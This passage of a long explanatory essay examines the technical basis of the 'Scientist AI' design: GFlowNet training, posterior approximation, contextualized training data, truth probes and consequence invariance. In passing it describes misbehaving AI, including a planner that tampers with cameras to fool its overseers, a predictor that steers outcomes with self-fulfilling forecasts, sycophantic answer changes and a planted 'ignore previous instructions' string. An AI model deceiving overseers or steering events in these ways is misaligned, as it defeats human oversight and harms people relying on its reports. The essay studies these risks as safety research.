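For example, suppose the objects are three theories about why animals on a farm fall ill. Either the feed is to blame (score 1), or the water is (score 2), or both are (score 5). Construction starts from an empty list of causes and uses the following parts:

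- A state is a partly or fully built object, such as the list that contains only "feed".
- An action changes the state by adding a cause, or ends the construction.
- The forward policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The network learns this.
- The backward policy gives the probability that construction reached a state from each of its possible predecessors. The list "feed and water" can come from "feed" or from "water", and a designer can simply set both probabilities to 1/2.
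- The reward R(x) is the score of the finished object x.

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, gave a condition that connects these parts. For every sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that starts from the empty list and ends in a finished object x, it requires

Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀ | s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | sₙ)

where P_F is the forward policy, P_B is the backward policy, and Z is a single number that the network learns as well. When the condition holds for every sequence, Z equals the sum of all the rewards. If the rewards are prior times likelihood, that sum is P(D).

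The
 process is like water flowing through pipes. In the farm example, 8 litres enter at the empty list, and 1, 2 and 5 litres leave at the three theories. Half of the last 5 litres arrives through "feed" and half through "water", so 3.5 litres must first flow to "feed" and 4.5 to "water". These flows determine the forward policy.

| Order of construction | Forward side | Backward side |
|---|---|---|
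| feed, stop | 8 × 3.5/8 × 1/3.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| water, stop | 8 × 4.5/8 × 2/4.5 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| feed, water, stop | 8 × 3.5/8 × 2.5/3.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 |
| water, feed, stop | 8 × 4.5/8 × 2.5/4.5 = 2.5 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 |

Two routes lead to the theory that includes both causes, and each carries 2.5 of the total flow of 8, so the network produces this theory with probability 5/8.

The training loss for a sequence is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Suppose an untrained network starts with Z = 4 and chooses between two available actions with equal probability. For the route "feed, water, stop", the forward side is 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 instead of 2.5. The loss is (ln 0.4)² ≈ 0.84, and the update raises Z and the probabilities of those actions. Whitammer and colleagues proved that a network with zero loss on every sequence samples in exact proportion to the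 reward. Earlier losses compared neighbouring states. According to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), these losses need many updates to carry information from a finished object back to the first steps, whereas trajectory balance adjusts the whole sequence at once.

### Tests on causal graphs

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to build causal graphs one arrow at a time, using one of the earlier losses. Their program blocked any arrow that would close a loop. With five variables, they could compute the exact posterior by scoring all 29,281 possible graphs. They did this for 20 random causal networks, drawing 100 data points from each. The probabilities the GFlowNet gave to individual arrows and to longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. With 20 variables, an exact check was impossible, but the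 method was competitive with the alternatives at recovering the graphs that had generated the data.

The GFlowNet did less well on real data. Deleu and colleagues used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells and compared the results with a graph of 17 arrows that biologists had inferred earlier. They scored each method by the chance that it gave a random arrow from that graph a higher probability than a random arrow outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. The GFlowNet scored 0.541, and six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. None of the methods recovered much of the reference graph, although that graph may be wrong.

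A second protein test is more informative, because other researchers had already calculated the exact posterior probability of each arrow. It used 5,400 measurements, many of them from cells that experimenters had treated to change particular proteins. The exact probabilities scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and a traditional sampling method 0.665. The GFlowNet's advantage over guessing was thus a little under two thirds of the exact posterior's, on a problem with only 11 variables. Deleu and colleagues also warned that their method may have difficulty as the dataset grows, which would limit its use in a system meant to learn from a large part of what people have written.

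### Tests on language models

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a 6-billion-parameter language model in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. In a preliminary test, they prompted it for random whole numbers up to 100. The original model produced some numbers much more often than others. Training with PPO, a standard method that maximises reward, taught it to produce valid numbers but left the distribution uneven, because every valid number received the same reward. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost perfectly even, reducing its relative entropy to the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

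In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues treated the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as a latent variable. They scored each chain by the joint probability that the original language model gave to the chain and the correct answer. With only 10 labelled examples, the trained model was 10.9 percentage points more accurate at classifying sentences as subjective or objective than a model fine-tuned in the usual way. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, it beat both ordinary fine-tuning and PPO by 63 percent.

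The GFlowNet learns to sample from the language model's own posterior, because that model supplies the scores. If the model gives a faulty argument a high score, an accurate sampler will produce that argument often. For a scientist AI, the scores would have to come from a predictor that is already reliable.

Later work made the method faster and applied it to larger models. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) had some processors generate samples continuously while others trained the network on them, and reported that this made training at least four times faster. Training can use slightly outdated samples because the trajectory balance condition applies to every sequence, whichever version of the network produced it. In *FlowRL*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a related loss on models with up to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics benchmarks,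 the largest model was on average about 10 percentage points more accurate when trained with FlowRL than with GRPO, and about 5 points more accurate than with PPO. Both GRPO and PPO maximise reward.

These experiments show that such losses work on language models of a useful size. But both projects started from pretrained models and rewarded them for performing tasks well, so the distribution the models learned to match was unrelated to the evidence for theories about the world.

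### Whether this is reinforcement learning

Hu and colleagues call GFlowNets "diversity-seeking reinforcement learning algorithms", and GFlowNets share more than terminology with reinforcement learning. This is awkward for Scientist AI, whose proponents distrust reinforcement learning.

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the system spreads its choices. If the reward for each of the three objects with scores 1, 2 and 5 is the natural logarithm of its score, always choosing the third object earns ln 5, or 1.61, and no bonus. Choosing with probabilities 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8 earns an average reward of 1.18 and a bonus of 0.90. The total of 2.08 is the highest possible, so a system that maximises this sum samples exactly as a GFlowNet does. If the bonus counts half as much, the best probabilities become 1/30, 4/30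 and 25/30, and without the bonus the system always chooses the third object.

This simple version works only if each object can be built in just one way. In the farm example, it would weight each of the four routes by the score of the theory at its end, giving 1, 2, 5 and 5. The theory that blames both causes would then come up 10 times out of 13 instead of 5 out of 8. Tiapkin and Naumov (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed how to choose the reward and the bonus so that the equivalence holds in general. In effect, the reward for a route has to include its backward probabilities, which reduces the last two weights to 2.5 each. They also found that standard algorithms for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning could compete with specialised GFlowNet methods.

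A scientist AI trained with GFlowNets would therefore use reinforcement learning in the mathematical sense, so the designers' objection to reinforcement learning must be about what the reward measures. Under consequence invariance, a theory's score depends only on the prior and the recorded data, so nothing the system causes after its release can change that score.

This is a reasonable distinction, but it means that safety depends on the reward and not on the algorithm. A company could use the same loss to reward answers that users like. A GFlowNet also learns to choose its early steps for what they lead to, which is a simple form of planning, even if it only plans theories. The 2025 paper considers whether training in a simulated environment could still induce reward tampering, and notes that the proposed system would keep several hypotheses at once, retain no memory between questions,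 and answer all kinds of questions, not only those about how to reach a goal. The 2026 design reduces the concern somewhat, because the predictor only returns probabilities and the Explainer generates text step by step.

### Other ways to approximate a posterior

The traditional method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. In the simplest version, the program proposes a move from one theory to a neighbouring one, such as by adding or removing an arrow. It always accepts a move to a higher score, and accepts a move to a lower one with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old. A move from a score of 5 to a score of 1 succeeds one time in five. Over a long enough run, the program visits each theory in proportion to its score.

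However, good theories can be far apart. If every path from one to another begins with a theory that scores 2,000 times worse, the program will need about 2,000 tries to take the first step. It also has to start again for each new question. A GFlowNet builds every sample from scratch, so it doesn't have to cross such gaps, and its training may help it find promising theories that resemble ones it was trained on. But MCMC needs no training. On the 853 protein measurements, one of the older MCMC methods found a higher-scoring group of graphs than the GFlowNet did.

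Variational methods choose a family of distributions that are easy to compute with and adjust one to be as close as possible to the posterior. They are fast, but the usual measure of closeness penalises including implausible theories more heavily than leaving out plausible ones, so the result often covers only one group of good theories. GFlowNets are closely related to these methods. Whitammer and colleagues proved that trajectory balance is equivalent to minimising a measure of this kind when the network trains only on its own samples. In practice, trajectory balance has the advantage that it also works with samples from other sources, which can direct the network to theories it has missed.

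The simplest option is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. This often works well, but the networks don't represent theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and they can all make the same mistake.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) showed how much computation more accurate sampling takes. The researchers used 512 of Google's TPU chips to apply a precise form of MCMC to a 20-layer network that classifies small images. The network had roughly 270,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each sample took about 70,000 passes through the training images, and all the samples together took more than 60 million, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training. The predictions were more accurate than an ensemble's on normal images, but surprisingly poor on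 corrupted ones. Ensembles came closer to the MCMC results than a standard variational method did.

Approximations that need less compute have been used on much larger networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 language models with a variational method, using almost the same amount of compute as ordinary training. Nobody has a precise set of samples for networks of that size to check the approximation against.

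These computing requirements don't carry over directly to the Scientist AI. Izmailov and colleagues sampled many versions of a network's parameters, whereas Bengio and colleagues want one network that generates many theories. A theory can be much shorter than a list of parameters, so it should be easier to sample. But the space of all theories in natural language and code is far less regular than the parameter space of one small network, and no comparable reference exists for it.

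### What a trained network can miss

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. The searcher learns the height only of the places they visit, so they can guess where other mountains might be but can't be sure of having found them all without going everywhere.

The farm example shows why the training loss doesn't reveal a missed theory. Suppose the network never tries the combination of feed and water, which is the best theory. It can then learn Z = 3 and produce the two remaining theories with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The trajectory balance condition holds exactly for both, so the loss on every sequence in training is zero. The proof by Whitammer and colleagues excludes this case by requiring zero loss on all sequences. In practice, researchers add random actions, reuse old samples and make the network's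 choices more varied during training. None of these methods guarantees that training will visit one particular theory among 10⁷² in a reasonable time.

If the missing theory is the only one that predicts an accident, the average will understate the danger. The 2025 paper deals better with smaller errors, where the network has found roughly the right theory but some details are wrong. The system could estimate its own margin of error and become more cautious. For example, if a guardrail blocks actions with a risk above 1 percent and its estimates can be off by 0.4 percentage points, it should block any action with an estimated risk above 0.6 percent. This helps only if the estimated margin is right, and a network that has never come across a theory has little basis for accounting for it in the margin.

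Amortization adds its own error because one set of parameters has to serve every question. This error, called the amortization gap, is the accuracy lost compared with fitting an approximation to each question separately. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) found that in models of images this gap often accounted for more of the error than the limits of the chosen family of distributions. A larger network can reduce the gap. More computation on an individual question can also reduce it, which is one reason for the predictor's slow answers.

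### Whether more computation is enough

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that their system would become more accurate and trustworthy with more computing power. The loss is zero only when the network's probabilities are correct, and the system can generate as many training examples as it needs from its own theories. They therefore expected computing power to be the only limit on how closely the network approaches the posterior.

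Although a single best solution exists, training may not reach it. Training changes the parameters in small steps and can stall while the loss is still above zero. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume convergence, meaning that as training continues, the predictor's error falls below an ever smaller tolerance on all but a vanishing share of the questions it will receive in use.

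From this assumption, they prove that confident mistakes, such as an answer above 95 percent when the posterior is below 90 percent, become rare. The proof is a few lines long because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It gives no estimate of how much computation is needed, and the hardness results suggest that some questions would need an impractical amount. The mistakes are also rare only among the questions people normally ask, so a question about an unprecedented hazard could still get a confidently wrong answer.

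### How close this is to frontier scale

According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried these inference methods only on specialised theories, short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models. FlowRL has since shown that a related loss works with 32 billion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI described a reinforcement learning loss that closely resembles trajectory balance in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. However, Kimi K2's training repeatedly resets the starting point from which it measures changes, so each round pushes the model further towards high rewards. With scores of 1, 2 and 5 and equal starting probabilities, the third object would come up 93 percent of the time after three rounds. Kimi K2's training suggests that the computation is feasible at this scale, but the resets gradually turn the method into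 reward maximisation.

LawZero also rules out the cheapest way to build a large predictor, which is to start from a pretrained language model. The language-model experiments with GFlowNet-type losses all started from one, so the model already had a command of language and much factual knowledge. The 2026 paper says that the predictor should not start this way, because the paper's safety argument requires training on contextualized data. LawZero would therefore have to pay for the equivalent of a language model's entire pretraining before it could learn whether the method works at full scale.

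Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns, with the same architecture, dataset and amount of computation, because contextualization adds information to the text without removing any. They describe this as an engineering requirement that they haven't tested. The estimate of equal computation looks optimistic, since the predictor has to learn about unobserved statements as well as recorded ones. If training evaluated ten unobserved statements for each record, it would need roughly ten times as many evaluations, unless the network could process the statements together.

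Published results so far include accurate posteriors for five-variable graphs and distribution-matching losses on large pretrained models. Neither comes close to a posterior over general theories of the world at frontier scale. The 2026 paper allows for an intermediate step, in which researchers fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective and compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. This would take far less compute than training from scratch, but the new model could keep any drives the original acquired by imitating people.

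## Learning what is true from what people say

Even an exact posterior gives bad answers if every sentence people write is entered in the data as a fact. Suppose 60 percent of the web pages that mention how much of their brains people use repeat the myth that the figure is 10 percent. A language model trained on those pages minimizes its log loss by giving "10 percent" a probability of 0.6. That probability matches how often the claim appears on the pages, but the claim is false. *Truthful AI* (2021) argued that this kind of training is unlikely to make a system truthful by default. One of the more demanding remedies it considered was to change the text that models learn to imitate, and the scientist AI design uses a version of it.

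### Reporting what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then searches for actions that make the predicted images look good. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras, so the images look fine while something terrible happens. To predict the faked images, the AI has to represent the tampering internally. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the AI to report such facts when asked.

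In the main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. People label cases simple enough for them to judge, and the AI learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Two ways of answering fit all these labels. A "direct translator" reads the answer from the AI's internal picture of the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give different answers only when a thief fools the cameras, and nobody can label those cases correctly.

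Simple fixes tend to fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward answers that vary more with the AI's internal state, because a human simulator's answers should depend less on that state. But whenever a person would be unsure, a human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities. Its answers would then vary enough to earn the reward without being more truthful.

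A scientist AI would have the same fault if its predictor learned to treat "X is true" as meaning "a well-informed person would say X".

### Facts and communication acts

Contextualization, which Bengio called "truthification" in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), sorts training records into two kinds. Measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as factual observations, like the rain gauge log in the Montreal example. Everything else, like the newspaper column, becomes a communication act, which records who expressed what, where and when. This includes the claims in scientific papers, so the predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus. It also includes utterances that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because it is still true that someone said them.

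Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The training record includes only that the FAQ stated this. The claim that the Earth really accelerates upwards is a separate hypothesis, and they expect the predictor to give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. For instance, gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator, but a rigid disc accelerating upwards would produce the same reading everywhere.

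For contrast, they offer "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact. This is a doubtful case by their own definition, because astronomers inferred the orbit from many observations rather than measuring it directly. The pipeline's designers will therefore have to decide which scientific conclusions are secure enough to count as facts.

Contextualization does much more harm when it records a false statement as a fact than when it records a true statement as somebody's claim. In the first case, Bayes' rule gives the false statement a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. In the second, the predictor can still infer from other evidence that the statement is true. This is a good reason to make communication acts the default. The same reasoning applies to measurements. In the vault example, it is safer to record that a certain camera produced a certain image at a certain time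 than to record that the diamond was there. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to make occasional errors, and suggest checking data quality and withholding more answers in safety-critical uses.

News articles show how difficult it could be to write the contextualization algorithm, which the 2026 paper leaves unspecified. *FactAppeal* (2025) is a scheme for labelling factual statements in the news with their source, the source's credentials, and the time and place of the statement. Its guidelines have to cover sentences that contain several claims from several sources, and phrases like "sources say" that identify nobody. The algorithm would have to handle such cases across the wide range of text that language models learn from.

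The format may also give some protection against manipulation. If an attacker hides the words "ignore previous instructions" in a document, the predictor receives them as a record of what someone wrote, not as an instruction. If an attacker plants a false claim, the predictor weighs the possibility that it is true against other explanations for why someone wrote it. However, Bengio and colleagues don't rule out attacks on the contextualization software, which could put a falsehood among the facts.

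### Inferring the truth from sources that disagree

If the predictor learned only from these records, it would get good at predicting who says what, but on most subjects it would get no practice in judging whether a claim is true. So when a record reports that someone asserted X, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include "X is true" among the latent variables that might explain the record. The predictor must then give X a probability, which training adjusts according to how well X helps to explain the data. Other latent variables can describe the speaker's motives.

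Suppose 10 percent of the wells in a district contain arsenic. A laboratory writes that one well contains arsenic, and a neighbour writes that it does not. The laboratory is right 95 percent of the time and the neighbour 60 percent, and their errors are independent.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Laboratory reports arsenic | Neighbour calls the well clean | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
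| Contaminated | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.58 |
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.027 | 0.42 |

With the laboratory's letter alone, the probability of contamination would be 68 percent, and the neighbour's statement lowers it to 58. A developer selling the land might call the well clean 99 percent of the time if it were clean and 95 percent of the time if it weren't. If the developer had written instead of the neighbour, the probability would fall only to 67 percent, because the statement would be almost no evidence either way. The predictor should learn to discount such statements, whereas a system that imitates text might learn to write them.

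The dates and sources in the records matter too. If nine websites copied the neighbour's statement and the predictor treated all ten statements as independent, its probability of contamination would fall to 3.5 percent, although nobody had learned anything new about the well.

The predictor must also learn how reliable each source is. If someone later measures the arsenic in 100 of the wells that the laboratory reported on, the predictor can treat the readings as factual observations and learn how often the laboratory was right. On subjects without measurements, it can judge sources mostly by how well they agree with one another.

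### Whether facts explain text better than beliefs do

The rule includes the truth of each claim among the possible explanations for why people make it, but doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give facts a central role. They argue that facts usually cause people's beliefs, which cause what people write. One fact can also explain statements in many contexts, whereas a model built only from records of who said what has to explain each statement separately.

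A historical error shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and stomach acid caused most stomach ulcers. Suppose 18 of 20 medical texts of the period assert this and two deny it. If each text is equally likely to assert or deny it, recording all their claims takes 20 bits. If a single shared cause instead makes each text 90 percent likely to assert it, recording the claims takes about 9.4 bits and specifying the cause takes one more, for a total of 10.4. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore strongly favours the shared cause.

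But the shared cause could be "Stress causes most ulcers" or "Most doctors believe that stress causes ulcers", and both save the same number of bits. Only the second was true, since a bacterium turned out to cause a large share of ulcers. Bengio and colleagues show that facts explain text better than isolated records of speech do, but not that they explain it better than widely shared beliefs, which also account for many texts at once. Beliefs are themselves facts about people, so the predictor could explain text mostly through facts without learning anything true about ulcers.

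Measurements can distinguish between the two explanations. If the dataset included tissue samples that showed bacteria in patients' stomachs, the medical belief would not explain those samples. A predictor might then detect the error before doctors did. Without such measurements, an honest predictor would repeat the mistake.

### Whether "true" keeps its meaning

The second assumption is that a statement in factual wording has the same meaning in the predictor's output as in ordinary use, even on subjects where no training record was labelled as fact. Agreement between sources can't guarantee this. Suppose three sources are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time about claims that are as likely to be true as false. A model that swaps "true" and "false" and assigns the sources accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent predicts the same pattern of agreement.

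Bengio and colleagues rely on what they call semantic anchoring. The same words can appear in a measurement, a claim and a hypothesis, and a network compresses the data best if it gives them the same meaning in all three. That meaning also has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and logical consequences. This is a convincing answer to the problem of reversed meaning, because a few measurements in the same wording would contradict the reversed version.

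The argument is less convincing against the human simulator. If "X is true" meant "well-informed people would conclude X", the predictor's answers would still be consistent across translations and paraphrases, and would match the facts wherever people had judged correctly. Only measurements that contradict informed opinion would be evidence against this meaning. Its main disadvantage is that simulating a person's judgement takes extra computation, but the amount may be small because the predictor has to model people anyway to explain what they write.

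When someone asked Bengio after his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said the meanings of latent variables might drift. He has arguments against this but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested comparing the meanings with those of an ordinary language model. This check could detect a word whose meaning had drifted from everyday use. It probably couldn't detect a human simulator, because an ordinary language model has also learned what people would say.

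Moral claims raise a different problem, because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true. Bengio and colleagues point out that everyone can accept that a certain person said "torture is wrong". They treat "Red is the best color" as an expression of preference, and record only who expressed it. But the rule about latent variables requires deciding whether "torture is wrong" is a similar expression or a claim whose truth the system should estimate, and either choice takes a side in the dispute. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false, and don't promise that the system will converge to moral truth. A user could still ask how many people in a country would call a policy unjust, because that question has a definite answer.

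### Knowledge that the predictor can't put into words

Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves ELK. Users can ask about anything that a sentence can express, including things nobody has observed. But the network may have internal representations that it cannot express in language, and users could not get the knowledge in them by asking questions. They add that a hidden goal could in principle make use of this gap.

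In his talk, Bengio argued that the gap is tolerable for safety. He treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computation, its confident answers should be correct, though it might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. In the vault example, an operator can treat "unknown" as a warning. The dangerous answer is a confident statement that the diamond is safe when it is gone, as a human simulator would say. The safety of a partial solution therefore still depends on factual wording keeping its meaning.

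### What language models represent as true

Researchers can study part of this question in existing language models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Its tests distinguished true statements from ones that are merely likely to appear in training text, but not from widely believed ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" found in such studies as consistency with most of the training examples. That consistency would help a model reject an unusual falsehood, but not one that most people believe.

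In the most detailed recent study, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement, mainly in a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The statements were true or false by definition, by logic, as facts about the world, within a work of fiction, or as judgements of ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This suggests that the model has a fairly general representation of truth, but not quite the one a scientist AI needs. The dataset counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, so a probe that works on both fiction and physics may be detecting agreement with the relevant texts rather than truth about the world.

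The probes did much worse when Llama changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise, scoring about 0.55 at detecting such answers, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so the information was present. Probes trained on four of the kinds scored 0.74 at detecting these answers in the model before its chat training, but only 0.62 afterwards. This drop fits the designers' suspicion of training on human approval, although it doesn't test their alternative. Ying and colleagues also found that strengthening the most general truth signal made the model's answers slightly worse, so the model may represent truth without using that representation to choose what to say.

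Further training doesn't reliably help. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths. One such truth was that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training progressed, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true.

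Current models also have trouble distinguishing whether a claim is true from whether someone believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that GPT-4o and other models often failed to acknowledge a user's belief when it contradicted what the models had learned. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested 18 verbs for expressing belief and studied how models, when asked whether a user believes something, instead check whether it is true. Contextualization would give the two questions different forms, which should make them easier to tell apart.

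Nobody appears to have published a test of a model trained on contextualized data, and Bengio and colleagues leave this to future work. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a mark on a text can change how a model treats its content. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to accept false statements marked with a tag. They then tested the models on 50 false statements from two public datasets not used in training. The models accepted 74 to 100 percent of them without citing the prompt as the reason. In one series of training runs, acceptance of these statements rose from about 16 percent after 100 training examples to about 60 percent after 4,000.

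This is encouraging for contextualization because the tag's effect carried over to statements from new sources. But the tag also overrode what the models had learned about the world. A predictor that relied as heavily on its factual format would be very sensitive to any falsehood mislabeled as fact during contextualization.

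## Keeping answers independent of their own effects

Even a system that knows what "true" means has a problem when its answer can affect whether a statement is true. For example, a bank might fail because a forecaster said it would. Researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative predictions. Some are self-defeating, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a recommended driving route that becomes congested because so many people take it. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises work by the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who found that a famous formula for pricing options "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

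Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work with a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. If the newspaper prints the probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

Printing a forecast of 50 percent leads to a 47.6 percent chance of a run, and printing 70 percent leads to 71.8 percent. Only three forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 percent, stay exactly right after people read them. These are called fixed points.

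Now suppose that training prints forecasts and scores them by the log loss on what happens next.

| Printed forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The lowest possible loss comes from printing about 97 percent, which makes a run almost certain and also overstates the danger slightly.

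Bengio and colleagues treat this as two separate problems. The first is what training should teach the predictor about the bank, which they address with consequence invariance. The second is which number to output when several would be accurate, which they leave to the scaffold.

### The rule for training

Informally, consequence invariance forbids favouring a predictor because of what its answers would cause, even if those effects are only predicted or hoped for. This applies to the training objective, the updates to the network's parameters, and the choice between checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different stages of training. For example, if two checkpoints fit the stored records equally well, the developers may not choose one because its forecasts would earn their clients more money, even if they only estimated the earnings in a simulation.

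The rule removes the most direct source of any incentive for the predictor to influence what happens next, but the safety theorem also depends on further assumptions about what training might produce by accident. LawZero's press release makes a broader claim, describing the result as a predictor with no such incentive at all.

### Symmetry between possible futures

Bengio and colleagues also state the property mathematically. They divide everything the theories describe into a past, which contains the training records and whatever might have caused them, and a future, which includes the released answers. A shuffle, written σ, is a one-to-one rearrangement of the possible worlds. It leaves the past of every world as it was and moves each event to one with the same prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle σ, context x and statement y,

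Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where σx and σy are the statements that x and y turn into after the shuffle.

For a fair coin that someone will toss next year, a shuffle can swap heads and tails. An invariant predictor must give both sides the same probability, 50 percent. An invariant training objective must give equal losses to a predictor that puts heads at 60 percent and to its shuffled version, which puts tails at 60 percent. An objective that preferred one of them because the company profits from heads would break the symmetry. In an invariant training process, an update from one predictor to another must be exactly as likely as the update between their shuffled versions.

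The exact posterior satisfies the definition. By Bayes' rule, Pₙ(σy | σx) is the prior probability of σy, σx and the data together, divided by the prior probability of σx and the data. The shuffle doesn't change the data, because they lie in the past, and it doesn't change prior probabilities. The numerator and denominator therefore stay the same, and the fraction equals Pₙ(y | x). A predictor that always answers 50 percent is also invariant, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. A half-trained network will almost certainly violate invariance because its errors are lopsided. The design therefore requires the training process and its objective to be invariant, but not every predictor produced during training.

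A random walk shows what the symmetry can prevent. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at each turn. Any forecast between 25 and 75 percent that the next step will go right becomes the actual probability of that step. A predictor with the goal of moving the counter to 10 could forecast 75 percent whenever the counter was below 10 and 25 percent whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the counter would drift to 10 and stay near it.

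Swapping left and right is a valid shuffle here, provided that the prior treats all released forecasts as equally likely. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z)

where z is the counter's position and b(z) is the forecast for a step to the right, minus one half. The steering predictor has b(5) = 0.25 and b(−5) = 0.25, so it fails. An invariant predictor can pull the counter towards 10 on one side only if it pulls equally hard towards −10 on the other.

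Bengio and colleagues state two limits of this example. First, a predictor that always pushes the counter back to 0 passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. Second, the protection is limited by how many shuffles turn an event into a different event that the predictor's language can describe. They don't analyse how many such shuffles there are.

The limit on language matters a great deal outside toy examples. A bank's survival and its collapse have different causes and different probabilities, so no shuffle simply swaps them. A shuffle can still rearrange the random noise that helps decide the bank's fate, but the resulting event may be impossible to describe in a question of reasonable length. For most outcomes that people care about, the informal ban probably provides more protection than the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding real-world outcomes also breaks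 the symmetry, but they leave the exact relation between the two versions to future work.

### Treating an answer as an intervention

The predictor must still account for the effects of its answers, or its predictions about the bank would be wrong. The design represents each released answer as an intervention (a change made from outside), written do(answer = q).

An intervention differs from evidence. If the predictor learned that a good forecaster had put the risk of a run at 90 percent, it should raise its probability that the bank's accounts are bad, because the forecaster presumably had a reason. The intervention do(answer = 0.9) sets the answer without any such reason, so the predictor must leave that probability unchanged and work out only how depositors will react. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this with examples in do-notation and with small constructed cases in which a forecast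 affects its own outcome.

This makes the training target unambiguous. The posterior depends only on the prior and the fixed dataset, so in the bank example there is one right answer to "How likely is a run if the newspaper prints 10 percent?" and another to the same question about 90 percent. The predictor has to learn the function f, which is well defined even though it has three fixed points.

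Training must also keep the effects of answers from influencing what the predictor believes about the data. Bengio and colleagues offer one way to do this, a loss in two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Here Q_past is the predictor's answers about the records and their causes, and Q_future is its answers about what comes later. The first part of the loss fits explanations to the data, and the second makes forecasts agree with those explanations. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat Q_past as a fixed number when reducing the second part. Suppose the records suggest a 30 percent chance that depositors panic easily, which implies a 20 percent risk of a run, but the network forecasts 10 percent. The operator makes training reduce this mismatch by changing only the forecast, when it could otherwise change the belief about depositors.

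This assumes that the same causal laws govern past and future, since otherwise explanations of old records would be of little use for predicting new events. Both kinds of answer also come from one set of parameters, so in practice an update meant for the forecast can slightly shift the beliefs, and the first part of the loss then has to correct them. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether the construction satisfies the formal symmetry.

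### Which answer to release

Before releasing a number q, the scaffold checks whether it would remain correct once released:

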